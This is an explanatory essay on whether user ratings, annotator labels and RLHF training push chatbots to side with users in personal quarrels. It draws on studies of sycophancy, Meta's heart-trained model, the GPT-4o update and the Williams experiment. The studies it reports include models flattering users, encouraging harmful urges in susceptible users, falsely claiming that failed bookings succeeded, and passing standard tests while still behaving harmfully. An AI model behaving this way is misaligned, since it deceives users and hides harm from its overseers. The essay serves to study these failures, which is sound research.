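Ratings have some connection with return visits. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts a new Meta AI user gave on their first day was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of still being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%. These differences are small. If 20% of users would otherwise return, 8% higher odds would raise that to about 21.3%. Enthusiastic people may also both click and return more often, whatever the chatbot tells them.

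A company could instead look at whether users sound happier by the end. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) compares users' first three messages with their last three, in conversations with at least six. Conversations involving interpersonal advice, counselling, coaching or companionship typically ended slightly more positively than they began, though the most common result was no change. By design, the measure scores only the emotion users express, not what they are talking about. A user's relief at concluding that someone else was entirely at fault would therefore count as an improvement, as would relief after deciding to apologise.

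### How much the clicks can teach a model

Users click feedback buttons so rarely that comparing kinds of replies takes a lot of data. Suppose Meta AI's replies that took the user's side got 10% more hearts than its balanced ones, for a rate of 0.11% instead of the usual 0.10%. A researcher would need about 1.6 million replies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies could collect that many replies about quarrels and label each one by whether it takes the user's side.

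Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after filtering, and they say that how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open question. But across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from Han and colleagues' heart model had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts that users gave. Hearts therefore follow a stable pattern on average that a model can learn, even though any single heart provides little information.

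That pattern has a lot to do with tone. Users tended to give hearts to encouraging messages and to messages that ended a conversation pleasantly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues warn that, used alone, it would mainly capture positive tone. This supports the second camp's view that users reward warmth, at least for hearts. But a reward model that is poor at detecting false statements is also unlikely to detect an unfair judgment of someone's partner, so it would do little to discourage a cheerful reply that contained one.

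Reply B also ends with a question, which is a disadvantage unrelated to warmth or side-taking. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a user says their day is going badly. The heart model scored a reply that ended with encouragement and a list of resources higher than one that ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The two versions of Meta's chatbot that Han and colleagues trained partly on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. If users click when they feel a conversation is complete, reply A would get more clicks than reply B even from users who don't care whose side it takes. Yet asking a question is the easiest way for a chatbot to learn about the absent party.

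Han and colleagues' heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. The woman who wanted help writing an apology letter to her controlling boyfriend might have given a heart to a chatbot that wrote it and none to one that declined. In cases like hers, training a model on hearts could make it less protective of the user.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that user feedback looks ineffective partly because researchers rely on AI judges to evaluate the results. They had models revise answers with and without users' feedback, using both natural conversations and artificial ones with a known correct answer. Revisions made with feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. When a fix was possible only with the feedback, AI judges often failed to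 recognise the corrected answer and preferred a worse one.

This is a good reason not to dismiss feedback as noise, but it is less reassuring in a quarrel, where there is usually no known correct answer. If the dinner user responds to reply B with "stop making excuses for them", the message makes clear what the user wants, but a revision that followed it would be much like reply A.

Such objections are common in real use. According to Anthropic, people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations seeking relationship guidance, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all personal guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those with pushback and 9% of those without. Some of the users who pushed back were probably correcting a misunderstanding, and a developer who trains on their objections would need to distinguish them from users who only wanted Claude to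 agree.

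## Labels from paid annotators and from one-sided accounts

Paid annotators have no pride at stake in a user's quarrel, but they read only the user's message. If anyone who reads that message tends to agree with the user, replacing user ratings with annotators' labels would do little to stop rewarding models for taking the user's side.

### Whether annotators reward agreement

The earliest evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the Anthropic paper that Fortune quoted. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each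 feature raised a reply's chance of being picked.

No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so matching the user's beliefs and preferences raised it from 50% to about 56% at most. That is a slightly weaker preference than the 60–40 split discussed earlier. Matching was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies.

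In another experiment, the raters had no belief of their own to defend. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one. Crowdworkers then chose between a reply that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed persuasively. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had no internet access, so some presumably chose the agreeing reply because they couldn't tell it was wrong. Annotators reading about the dinner are in a worse position, because they can't work out from general knowledge why the partner left.

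*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from three kinds of rater. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, who compare answers from two models. HH-RLHF workers choose replies as if they had written the request. Community Alignment, a project on how values differ, asks annotators in five countries to choose among four replies. A model graded how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

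| Dataset | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users) | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (paid workers in the user's role) | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties. Without them, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

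The last column shows that when the user's claim about a moral or personal matter was wrong, ordinary users leaned strongly towards agreement and both groups of annotators hardly did. This is only weak evidence for replacing users with annotators, because the three groups judged different replies to different requests. Some of these figures may also rest on little more than 100 comparisons, in which case they could be off by more than ten points either way.

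A one-sided account of a quarrel is also more like a contested claim than a refuted one. On contested claims, the paid workers in HH-RLHF preferred agreement nearly as much as the users did. The Community Alignment annotators did not, and they showed no preference for agreement in the part of their data closest to the dinner example. When American annotators judged replies to moral or interpersonal claims that nobody could verify, they preferred the more agreeable reply in 21.1% of 717 comparisons and the less agreeable one in 21.2%. Raters' choices may therefore depend less on whether they have a stake in the quarrel than on whose perspective they are told to take.

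Raters also disliked unfair criticism. In Chatbot Arena, preferred replies were 4.1 points less likely than rejected ones to dispute a claim that was right, and only 2.0 points more likely to agree when they shouldn't have. In HH-RLHF, the differences were 2.5 and 2.3 points. Some of the raters' apparent preference for agreement is therefore probably a reasonable dislike of replies like C.

### Agreement in advice

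In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined preference labels for advice. Besides emotional validation and the two-sided moral test, the published benchmark measures indirectness (making suggestions instead of telling the user what to do) and framing (accepting the assumptions in the user's question).

GPT-4o judged whether each reply validated the user, was indirect, and accepted the user's framing. For each measure, the researchers subtracted the rate for human replies from the rate for each model. On open-ended requests for advice, the 11 models validated users far more often than people did. They were indirect in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The models were also given 3,777 statements that contained an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and left the assumption unchallenged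 in 86% of cases.

To find out whether raters encourage these habits, the researchers scored preferred and rejected replies to about 1,400 personal questions from three datasets. Validation appeared in 38% of preferred replies and 33% of rejected ones, and indirectness appeared in 58% of preferred replies and 54% of rejected ones. Framing showed no significant difference. These figures are weak evidence about paid annotators, because GPT-4 produced the scores in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and people rated their own conversations in another, PRISM.

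HH-RLHF is a better test. In the half where workers chose the more helpful reply, 79% of preferred replies accepted the user's framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones. In the half where they chose the less harmful reply, the preference reversed: 31% of preferred replies accepted the framing, compared with 49% of rejected ones. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many refusals among the harmless replies. Most of the requests didn't involve a quarrel, and a reply that questions the premise of an everyday request is often unhelpful. But the reversal again suggests that how much raters favor replies that go along with the user depends on what the developer asks them to look for.

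The researchers did not apply the moral measure to any preference data. They found that raters slightly favour comforting replies, which is evidence about c in the rating equation but not about b.

### A preference model trained on broader goals

Annotators' labels are used to train a preference model, which then helps train the chatbot. Developers can test the preference model directly. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, tested one about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user asked the chatbot to confirm a belief or decide something for them. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to provoke a disempowering reply, such as a verdict on a question of values that the user should settle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 marked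 the disempowering ones.

The preference model then selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups of these replies. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly changed as the groups grew. It would have risen if the model generally scored such replies higher than the alternatives, and fallen if it scored them lower. The model sometimes scored a disempowering reply above an available alternative, but not consistently. Users' thumbs-ups had suggested a stronger preference for disempowering replies, so the labels used to train this preference model may have been more neutral than those ratings.

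A flat result could still hide some partisanship, because replies A and C both count as disempowering. A preference model that scored A high and C low could come out roughly even overall. The marking was also noisy. Some replies with identical advice received different marks because only one included a phrase like "but you know best".

### What each side leaves out

Annotators who don't want to please the user still depend on what the user wrote. *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman, 1990) compared people's accounts of a time when someone had angered them and a time when they had angered someone else. As victims, people tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible and the harm as lasting. As perpetrators, they tended to describe their own behaviour as understandable and the incident as isolated and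 over.

The dinner message is a typical victim's account, in which the partner leaves for no stated reason and the user is still humiliated hours later. The partner would probably start the story earlier, with whatever made leaving seem reasonable, and might describe the matter as finished.

People may remember different kinds of events when they think of being hurt than when they think of hurting someone. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, removed this difference by having everyone read the same story while identifying with either its victim or its perpetrator. Participants then retold the story, and the role they had taken distorted their retellings.

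A University of Tartu study, *Adult Narratives of Conflict in Romantic Relationships*, similarly found that people wrote more about the other person's behaviour and their own emotions when they were the victim, and more about their own behaviour and the other person's emotions when they were the wrongdoer. Like the victims, the dinner user reports what the partner did and how it felt. To judge the partner, an annotator would also need to know what the user and the family did and how the partner felt about it.

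Annotators may find it hard to see what a user's account leaves out. Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005), in *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, asked 112 children and teenagers for one story about being hurt and one about hurting someone else, and the victims' stories were as long and detailed as the perpetrators'. If the same is true of adults, an annotator can't spot a one-sided message by its vagueness. The user may not know what is missing either, since they may have been in the kitchen when their father made the remark.

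### How a fair rater can favour reply A

Suppose 100 users write about a partner who walked out of a family dinner. In 50 cases the partner had no good reason, and in the other 50 a relative had just insulted the partner. The first 50 users all describe an unexplained exit. Of the other 50, 10 mention the insult and 40 leave it out. Annotators therefore see 90 messages that describe an unexplained exit, and the partner was at fault in 50 of them, or 56%.

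An annotator who cares equally about both people and knows how often users leave things out would choose reply A over reply C all 90 times, because A is more likely to be right. The labels record only the choice, so a reward model trained on them would learn that A is clearly better, although A's verdict is wrong in 40 of the 90 cases.

Adding reply B helps only if the annotator worries enough about being unfair. Let g be the good that reply A does, compared with B, when the partner deserves the blame, and h the harm it does when the partner doesn't. The annotator should choose A when

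50g > 40h, or h < 1.25g

An annotator who thinks an unfair verdict does twice as much harm as a deserved one does good will choose B, while one who weighs the harm and the good equally will choose A. An annotator who assumes that users mention everything important will believe the partner was at fault in all 90 cases and choose A almost regardless of h. None of these annotators favours the user as a person, and all of them might have sided with the partner if the partner had written in and described the insult.

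An annotator's preference for one person and a one-sided account can produce the same label. Only the preference would still affect the label after the annotator heard the other side. Researchers could therefore separate the two by having the same annotators label the replies before and after reading the absent party's version.

Hiring more annotators would help with only some kinds of rater bias. Averaging their ratings cancels out individual quirks, but they all still read the same message. Sharma and colleagues suggested in 2023 that combining more people's preferences could improve preference models. That may work for misconceptions, which some raters are likely to recognise, but nobody in a larger group would know what the father said.

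Readers of r/AmITheAsshole often condemn writers based on the writers' own one-sided accounts, though. The man who announced his wife's pregnancy in front of his sister-in-law, for example, included the miscarriage in his post, and readers condemned him. Evidence bias is worst when the user doesn't know the damaging detail or doesn't think it worth mentioning.

### One conflict told from each side

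ELEPHANT's moral measure tests how models judge one-sided accounts. Cheng and colleagues started with posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong, and used GPT-4o to keep those in which the other person seemed clearly at fault. GPT-4o then rewrote each post from that person's point of view, producing 1,591 pairs. The researchers gave each model the two versions separately and asked only whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models told both narrators they were not in the wrong in 48% of the pairs.

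The table shows how often four of the models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5) gave each combination of verdicts. Newer versions have since replaced all four.

| Verdict on the pair | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared both narrators | 15% | 15% | 40% | 22% | 48% |
| Agreed with the forum | 27% | 41% | 56% | 73% | 24% |
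| Blamed only the original writer | 3% | 16% | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Blamed both narrators | 4% | 27% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| No clear verdict on at least one side | 51% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |

Claude and Gemini tie for the lowest rate of clearing both narrators, but for different reasons. Claude often gave no clear verdict, and when it did judge both narrators, it cleared both about 31% of the time. Gemini blamed both more often than it cleared both, so its low rate partly reflects harshness. GPT-5 cleared both more often than Claude or Gemini but was the most consistent of the four models.

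Cheng and colleagues interpret a double acquittal as a sign that the model affirms whichever side the user takes, but it could also come from evidence bias. In one original post, a man asks whether he was wrong to get angry at his mother-in-law, who had screamed at his wife until she took their crying baby out of the car seat on the highway. In GPT-4o's version, the mother-in-law asks whether she was wrong to yell at a son-in-law who "refused to do anything" about the crying and got angry at her daughter for trying to soothe the baby. An impartial reader might well sympathise with both narrators.

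The flipped posts may be unusually persuasive because a model wrote them. Qwen cleared the flipped narrator in every pair, and models on average validated the flipped narrators more than the original ones. The benchmark also assumes that people would side with only one narrator, but no people judged the flipped posts. The forum had condemned the flipped narrators after reading only the other person's account. If annotators judged both versions and cleared both narrators nearly as often as the models did, switching from users to annotators would do little to help the absent person.

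The results also depend on the kind of conflict, so a model's score on one set of conflicts is evidently a poor guide to how it will treat another. In a further test, Cheng and colleagues used 858 breaches of etiquette from 75 countries, each told by the offender and by the person offended. DeepSeek supported both sides in 65% of the forum pairs but only 11% of the etiquette breaches, while Gemini's rate rose from 15% to 49%.

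### Attempts to remove the bias

If models clear both narrators to please the user, they should do so less often when the user is taken out of the prompt. Cheng and colleagues had the posts rewritten in the third person, so that "I" became "someone" or "this person". Models became less validating, and the gap between them and people on open-ended requests fell from 50 to 40 percentage points. But they cleared both narrators in 54% of the pairs, up from 48%. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 35%, while GPT-5's rose from 22% to 36% and Qwen's from 62% to 98%.

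Evidence bias would predict this, because changing the pronouns doesn't change which facts are included. The result isn't conclusive, since models often still treated the narrator as the user. Qwen and Gemini repeatedly wrote "you" in over 90% of their replies to third-person requests for advice. Qwen's 98% may also mean that it clears almost anyone when it has to answer in one word.

Instructions also did not make models more selective about when to validate or challenge users. When told to validate users only where appropriate, GPT-4o validated them in about 93% of replies to open-ended requests, up from 78%. When told to challenge the user's framing where appropriate, it did so in about 98% of replies, compared with 40% for people. It accepted the user's framing less often when asked for two opposing perspectives, but the researchers doubt that people with a sensitive problem want two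 contradictory answers.

The researchers trained a small Llama model to prefer whichever kind of reply people had given to the same request. Its rate of emotional validation fell from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it, but similar training on framing left the model about as likely as before to accept the user's framing. A model can learn to drop a phrase such as "that's understandable" whatever the story, but it can't sensibly question the user's version of events without guessing what the story leaves out.

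The most promising result on conflicts came from training the same model on everyday dilemmas to prioritise one value. The version trained to prioritise responsibility supported both sides in 23% of pairs, down from 69%, while the version trained to prioritise honesty still did so in 59%. These versions could answer only yes or no, so it is unclear whether a full reply to a distressed user would improve as much. A version that always prioritises responsibility might also be too quick to blame someone like the woman who apologises to her controlling boyfriend.

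### Who the rater is

Two annotators can read the same account and fill its gaps differently. Stillwell and Baumeister's participants did this after only being asked to identify with a character, and HH-RLHF's workers had a similar task, judging replies as if they were the user. Even without such an instruction, an annotator whose partner once walked out on them might identify with the dinner user, and one whose in-laws have insulted them might identify with the partner. The experiments on roles make this plausible, but neither they nor the studies of preference labels tested it on annotators.

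According to Cheng and colleagues, forum readers more often side with writers who mention a boyfriend or husband than with those who mention a girlfriend or wife, and some models do the same. The gaps in the models were at most about ten percentage points. Readers may be quicker to blame an absent man, or quicker to believe a woman, since women probably write most of the posts about boyfriends. Or the men and women in these posts may have behaved differently. The result doesn't show whether male and female readers disagree.

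For politics, the closest evidence comes from experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which people thought chatbots that shared their views were unbiased. An annotator who shares a user's politics might therefore see a partisan reply about an argument over an election as fair. This should matter less in a quarrel about a dinner, unless the annotator's views on family duty or on men and women follow party lines.

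Nationality made little difference in the one comparison available. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Community Alignment's American annotators leaned towards agreement on contested moral or interpersonal claims by 5.0 points, compared with 3.3 for the whole group. They did not break the labels down by gender, politics or experience of conflict. A developer could do so cheaply by asking annotators a few questions about themselves and giving each of them some conflicts told from one side and some from the other.

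## How ratings change a model during training

Users' and annotators' choices mostly show mild preferences. In the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, the more agreeable reply won at most about 59% of the comparisons that had a winner. A model trained on such choices can still take the user's side almost every time, because training pushes it towards the replies with the highest reward rather than towards the mix of replies that raters chose.

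### From 55% of choices to 98% of replies

Suppose raters compare replies A and B to the dinner message and pick A 55 times out of 100. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of ln(55/45), or 0.20. The developer then trains the chatbot to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty keeps the chatbot's replies close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reasonably reliable.

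Say the starting model writes A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, and the trained model writes A with probability p. The best p is the one that maximises

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − β·[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first two terms are the average reward. The expression in square brackets, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. β is the price of that drift. At the best p, a slightly larger share of A would gain exactly as much reward as it cost in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

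ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) = (r_A − r_B)/β

which is the same as

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

The table applies this to a model that starts out writing A and B equally often.

| Reward gap | β | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies that take the user's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 55 | 98% |
| 0.05, after a second reward takes off 0.15 | 0.05 | 2.8 | 73% |
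| 0.125, after a second reward takes off 0.075 | 0.05 | 12 | 92.5% |

The raters are the same in every row. The model reproduces their 55–45 split only at β = 1, and any weaker penalty exaggerates it. In the last two rows, the developer adds a second reward that scores A lower than B, perhaps because annotators judged A less fair. Halving that second reward raises the share of partisan replies from 73% to 92.5%. A company can therefore make its model more partisan by weakening either the penalty or the second reward, even if users' preferences stay the same.

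An even smaller tilt would matter at a low β. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same formula to a preference that moves from 50% to 53%. This adds 0.12 to the reward gap, and at β = 0.05 the model would give the preferred kind of reply 92% of the time, up from 50%. They suspect that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer replies that validate immediately, but they have no data showing this. Their arithmetic still applies to any group of raters with a shared leaning. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by three.

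### When replies differ in quality

The example assumes that every partisan reply earns the same reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) let the rewards vary. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for this kind of training.) They prove that training to the optimum makes a behaviour more common only if the starting model's replies with that behaviour have a higher average exp(r/β) than its replies without it. When the penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards is enough.

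When the penalty is weak, a few exceptionally high-scoring replies can determine whether training raises or lowers the partisan share. Suppose balanced replies to the dinner message all score 0. Partisan replies score −0.1, except for one in a hundred that is so moving it scores 1. The average partisan reply still scores below 0, and at β = 1 training would lower the partisan share slightly, from 50% to 48%. At β = 0.2 it would raise the share to 68%, although a developer who checked only average scores would expect it to fall. Most of the partisan replies would then be the moving kind.

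Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the raters. The average gap depends on the average log-odds of their choices, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. If raters favour the partisan reply 60–40 in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99–1 in the tenth, where it is outrageous, they choose it 54% of the time overall. Yet partisan replies score lower on average. Heavy training would remove this protection against partisan replies, because the model could stop writing the outrageous ones and keep writing the milder ones.

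Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

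Optimisation therefore strengthens whichever preference the reward model already has, and for most of these questions it preferred the truth. A quarrel often has no correct answer to check a reply against, so a reward model may be less likely to score a balanced reply above a partisan one. But it may not favour partisan replies either. The Anthropic preference model described earlier showed almost no consistent preference for or against verdicts on users' lives, and with a gap near zero, even a very low β would change little.

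Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that raters prefer agreement most strongly when they wrote the prompt themselves, as happens with every thumbs-up. Chatbot Arena's users preferred agreement more strongly than Community Alignment's annotators did, which fits the conjecture, but the two groups rated different replies.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts just enough reward from agreeing replies to cancel the gap. In the dinner example that would be 0.20, so a second reward of 0.15 is too small. The correction applies only to prompts in which the user's belief is false, and it needs a detector that can tell soft endorsement from neutrality. They warn that training could exploit such a detector's mistakes. With quarrels, even choosing which prompts to correct is a problem, because the developer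 doesn't know which users have given a misleading account.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company responded by changing the model's hidden instructions on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

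The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. This resembles the last two rows of the table, in which the model becomes more partisan because the opposing reward is weaker.

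An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also says the company was already using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models. The update therefore seems to have given these ratings a new or larger role, so comparing the versions before and after it is not a clean test of training without user ratings against training with them.

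Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who appeared to like the new model. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the product. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it has become sycophantic. OpenAI's other pre-release tests also had good results, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well.

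Choosing between finished models by their user ratings also optimises for ratings, much as keeping the highest-scoring of several replies does. A company could therefore select for side-taking even if it never trained a model on user ratings.

Better memory may also have contributed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user placed before the message. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, without any further training. The increase was 21 points for GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI had updated, and 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6.

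The episode is good evidence that a model can become noticeably more sycophantic in a single update, and moderate evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI hedged its account of the causes and did not publish results for a version trained without those ratings. The evidence about quarrels is weaker. A model that fuels users' anger will presumably do so in some conversations about partners and colleagues, but OpenAI gave no figures on how often the updated model blamed someone who wasn't in the conversation.

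### Training on hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment isolates the effect of user ratings far better, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight they gave to the heart reward model. That weight was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for a moderate version and 0.3 for an aggressive one. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

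Hearts are so rare that the researchers had to over-sample them to train the heart model. Of the million training examples, 100,000 had received a heart. Each example included up to ten turns of the conversation. The model would score a new reply that had received a heart higher than one that hadn't about 85% of the time.

During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. People give more hearts in cheerful conversations than in sad ones, but this didn't affect what the chatbot learned because it only compared replies to the same message.

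Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Version | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| Aggressive | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The 9.7% figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1% to 19%, but the 28% increase is well established. In absolute terms, that increase is small, from 10 hearts per 10,000 replies to about 13.

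In one deployed product, training amplified the model's use of the word "bye". Replies that contained it were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and aggressive training made them four times as common. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the model said goodbye every time. The researchers tried different weights to limit such habits, but they consider complete prevention an unsolved problem.

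Most of the other changes were in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The researchers did not measure whether the model took users' sides. The first camp could see the increase in relationship support, where quarrels with partners would appear, as a sign that it had started to do so, but a warmer tone would explain the increase equally well.

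They could have tested this fairly easily by running all three versions on quarrels told once from each side, as ELEPHANT does, and checking whether the model tells both narrators they are not at fault more often as the weight on hearts rises. If it didn't, that would be strong evidence that training on these ratings makes a model warmer without making it take the user's side. If it did, the hearts would be the cause, since nothing else differed between the versions, though they might have worked indirectly by rewarding a warm style that makes a model more agreeable.

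Han and colleagues also recommend using the heart model's scores, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to decide which new models to release. The heart model predicted real reactions well enough for that purpose. But if users reward side-taking, that preference would influence which models Meta releases as well as how it trains them.

### Simulated users and the susceptible few

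Williams and colleagues show how much training on user ratings could change a model when users reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | An urge to do something harmful, such as drink, gamble, steal or be violent | Encourage it |
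| Action advice | Uncertainty about trying something risky for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| Booking assistance | A request for a ticket or reservation, when the booking tool always fails | Claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Political questions | A question that reveals the user's own politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

A second model simulated the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Training also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behave much worse.

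At first every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible and gave the model a short background note on each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the model. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to tell the two groups apart when they differed only in their favourite colour.

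This kind of targeting could hide side-taking from a company that looks only at averages. Suppose that 2% of users reward side-taking with a gap of 0.20, that the other 98% penalise it by the same amount, and that the model can tell the two groups apart. At β = 0.05, a model that began by taking sides half the time would do so in 98% of its replies to the first group and 2% of its replies to the second. The overall rate would fall from 50% to under 4%. The company might think that training on ratings had nearly eliminated side-taking, even though it had become much more common for the users who reward it.

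Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often missed how training had changed the models. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored about the same as before training.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training data. In therapy conversations, the added data improved the model's scores on the standard tests while the harmful behaviour continued, so the better scores could have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

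The second remedy was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In booking assistance, the model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one. In therapy talk, the filter recognised the worst replies, yet the model still learned to write them. Slightly harmful replies had received higher rewards than harmless ones, and training on them led the model to write more harmful ones. By analogy, a filter that removed "your partner is toxic" might let through "you deserve someone who stays", and a model rewarded for that reply could still learn to write the one the filter removed.

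The experiment is evidence about how a preference for bad advice affects a model during training, even when only a small minority of users have it. It does not show that real users reward side-taking, because the users were simulated and the researchers instructed them to reward bad advice. The experiment is also only loosely related to quarrels. Anger and violence were among the therapy topics, but those users wanted permission for their own behaviour, not a verdict on someone else's. Nobody checked whether the trained model was fair to the people they were angry with.

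### Side-taking without user ratings

A model may take sides before it learns from any user ratings. In the formula, ratings determine only the multiplier. The old odds come from pretraining on ordinary text and from supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate example replies. These odds greatly affect the result. With a reward gap of 0.20 and β = 0.2, a model that initially takes sides in 5% of its replies ends at 13%, while one that starts at 80% ends at 92%.

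In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from the pretrained base to the released chatbot, to find where sycophancy begins. They gave each version multiple-choice questions, sometimes preceded by a claim such as "I think the answer is B". The claim moved every base model towards the suggested answer, before any training on preferences. Much of the effect came from merely mentioning the option, and a claim from a professor had more influence than one from a stranger who was usually wrong.

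Giving way in conversation had a different origin, since this kind of sycophancy didn't require training on preference labels. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave way more often than its base, including those that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, which used preference labels, reduced the tendency in the Tülu 3 family, while in the OLMo 2 family it grew at each stage. The finding fits Anthropic's view that pushback from users makes Claude more sycophantic.

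Ratings could still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI says the example replies in its fine-tuning come from people or from existing models, and user ratings may have shaped those models. A model trained to imitate them could pick up a preference that its own users never expressed.

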